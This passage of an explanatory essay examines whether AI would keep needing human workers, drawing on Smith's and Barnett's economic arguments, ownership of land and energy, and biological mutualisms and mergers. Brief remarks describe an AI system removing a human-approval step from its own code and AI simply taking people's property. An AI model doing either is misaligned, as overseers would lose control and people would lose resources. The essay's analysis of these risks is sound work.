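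A common objection is that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for computing power, so using AI for a minor task would always mean giving up something better. As long as computing power is limited, some work would be left for people.

### When the resources are worth more elsewhere

This reasoning shows how to divide the work if both the robot and the person are available, but it does not show that keeping the person is worth the cost. In the example, the repair would take the robot 0.1 hours, in which it could make ten parts, so its owner would pay at most ten parts for an hour of human work.

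Suppose the energy, land and materials that support a person for an hour could instead run a robot for half an hour, long enough for it to make 50 parts. Whoever controlled those resources would get work worth at most ten parts by supporting the person instead. In an open market, the price of an hour's upkeep could rise to 50 parts, five times the most the person could earn in that hour.

The person would still have a comparative advantage in repairs but could not earn a living from it. Supporting the person is the better use of the resources if they would run a robot for less than 0.1 hours, but if they would run it for longer, whoever controls them gains more by diverting them. Smith describes a similar problem for working horses once urban land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals became more valuable for other uses.

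The result changes if robots are scarce. If every robot already runs around the clock, spare energy is no use to its owner until somebody builds more robots, so there is less reason to take it from people. Smith's optimism relies on a similar limit, computing power, which constrains AI but not people, whereas both need energy and land. He points out that the cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting computing power. Such a shortage protects people only while it lasts, and companies have a strong incentive to end it.

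Smith recognised this danger in the original essay. He thought most governments would limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before letting people starve. His 2026 repost gives the point more prominence. He wrote that the economic danger is more that AI will use up too much land and energy than that it will take every job. He called for laws to prevent this, though perhaps not a hard cap on data centres.

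### How wages could fall below the cost of living

Matthew Barnett reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a standard economic model. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as technology that can replace human workers in all tasks. In the model, output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K (such as factories and roads) and land W:

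Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

Since a is less than 1, the wage falls when labour increases and everything else stays the same. An AGI that can do any job counts as extra labour, and companies could copy it quickly.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AGI multiplies the labour supply by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, wages fall by only 37%, because land is then the only fixed input. A technology improvement of about 58% would then restore them.

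Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years because AGI would also speed up invention. He expects wages to fall later, when physical limits slow technological progress but land and energy are still scarce. Even 1% annual productivity growth, continued for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In an economy of people alone, wages cannot stay below the cost of survival, because workers would die and the resulting labour shortage would push wages back up. AGI would remove this floor, since machines could keep working for less than a person needs to live on. Barnett's personal estimate, which is not a result of the model, is that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

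He also argued that comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that both sides gain from trade, not that either gains enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* makes the same point about the number of jobs, and *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* adds that the principle doesn't determine who receives the gains.

### Why ownership matters more than wages

Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Smith accepts that people could become destitute if AI outbids them for energy, and Barnett accepts that trade could continue and wages might rise at first. Whether either outcome would be a disaster depends on who owns the land, energy and machines.

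Suppose a person owns enough land and energy to support two people, in the case where the resources that support one person for an hour could instead run a robot for half an hour. The owner could live on half of the resources and rent out the rest for up to 50 parts an hour. A neighbour who had the same skills and the same comparative advantage but owned nothing could earn at most ten parts an hour by working, which would not be enough to pay for food.

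Barnett has also made the optimistic case. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also have income from investments and other sources. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. People who own little or nothing would still need somebody to give them a share.

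Owners could lose their position too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started out rich but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. They also cite Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who suggested that people might become too weak to defend their property rights. Those rights protect people only if a court or government enforces them, and AI could make these institutions less responsive to people. Property rights also would not protect owners from an AI system that could simply take their property.

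The proposed remedies conflict over who may own property. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property because this gives them a stake in peace. Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership among possible safeguards, and Smith's optimism assumes that people own the AI and receive the profits. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a commenter asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein replied that this depends partly on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Such an advantage may keep trade going, but as the robot example shows, people may still earn too little from trade to live on.

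### Where the comparison with other species fails

Some plants have abandoned fungi they had long relied on, but this does not show how likely AI systems are to abandon people, because the two cases differ in several ways.

Nobody designed the plants or the fungi, but developers choose what an AI system needs and try to choose what it values. They could therefore make it depend on people deliberately, for example by requiring a person's approval before it acts. Such a dependence may be easy to remove, however. A fungus that has lost dozens of enzymes cannot readily regain them, but a programmer, or an AI system with access to its own code, might remove an approval step in an afternoon.

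Organisms usually become dependent by losing an ability they once had. AI systems have never been able to mine quartz or repair a power station, and people are trying to give them these abilities. People, however, risk losing abilities they already have. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it can replace them. People might then find it hard to take the work back, as communities do when young people no longer learn to hunt for honey.

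AI could also replace people's services within years or decades, whereas plant lineages and their fungi separated over many generations. Partners in nature sometimes had time to adapt or find another host. People would have less time, but unlike fungi, they can see the change coming and pass laws before it happens.

People also built AI systems and still own them, whereas in most mutualisms neither partner controls the other's existence. The relationship between people and working horses is a closer parallel, but there people were both the partner in control and the one that found a substitute. People control AI now, and under the argument they would lose out only if they gave up that control or failed to keep it.

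The economic reasoning about partners applies despite these differences, because a partner stops being worth supporting when a substitute is good enough, whether or not either side evolved. The partner's fate then depends partly on whether the two need the same resources. Honeyguides can live on insects, which people do not compete for, whereas the engineered yeast strains competed for nearly everything. AI systems do not need food, but they do need energy and land, as people do.

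### Whether people and AI could merge instead

Another biological comparison leads to the opposite prediction. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether people and AI could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on them as one unit. Their main precedent is the origin of complex cells, in which one microbe came to live permanently inside another. The inner microbe's descendants, mitochondria, now supply the cell with energy and cannot live outside it.

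If people and AI followed this path, they would grow more dependent on each other over time, and neither could abandon the other. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the outcome will depend on how societies govern AI.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology explains in *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), a statement on Rainey's later work, that a merger would require combined human–AI systems to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. Selection could then favour some combinations over others. A person and the AI assistant they rely on don't meet these conditions, since the person's children don't inherit the combination as a cell's descendants inherit its mitochondria.

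A merger would not necessarily be good for people either. Many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy, according to a statement from the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. Mitochondria have survived for more than a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes, and the cell controls much of what they do. People who became part of a larger unit might be as secure as mitochondria but have as little control over what they do.

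Researchers could tell the two predictions apart by measuring how much AI systems would lose without human work. If people and AI are merging, that loss should grow over time. If AI systems are on the way to abandoning people, it should shrink. Measuring people's dependence on AI is not enough, because that dependence could grow in either case.

People would be in the most danger if they came to depend on AI while AI did not depend on them. They would be like the symbionts in the computer simulation, which lost the ability to spread on their own while their hosts could still live without them.
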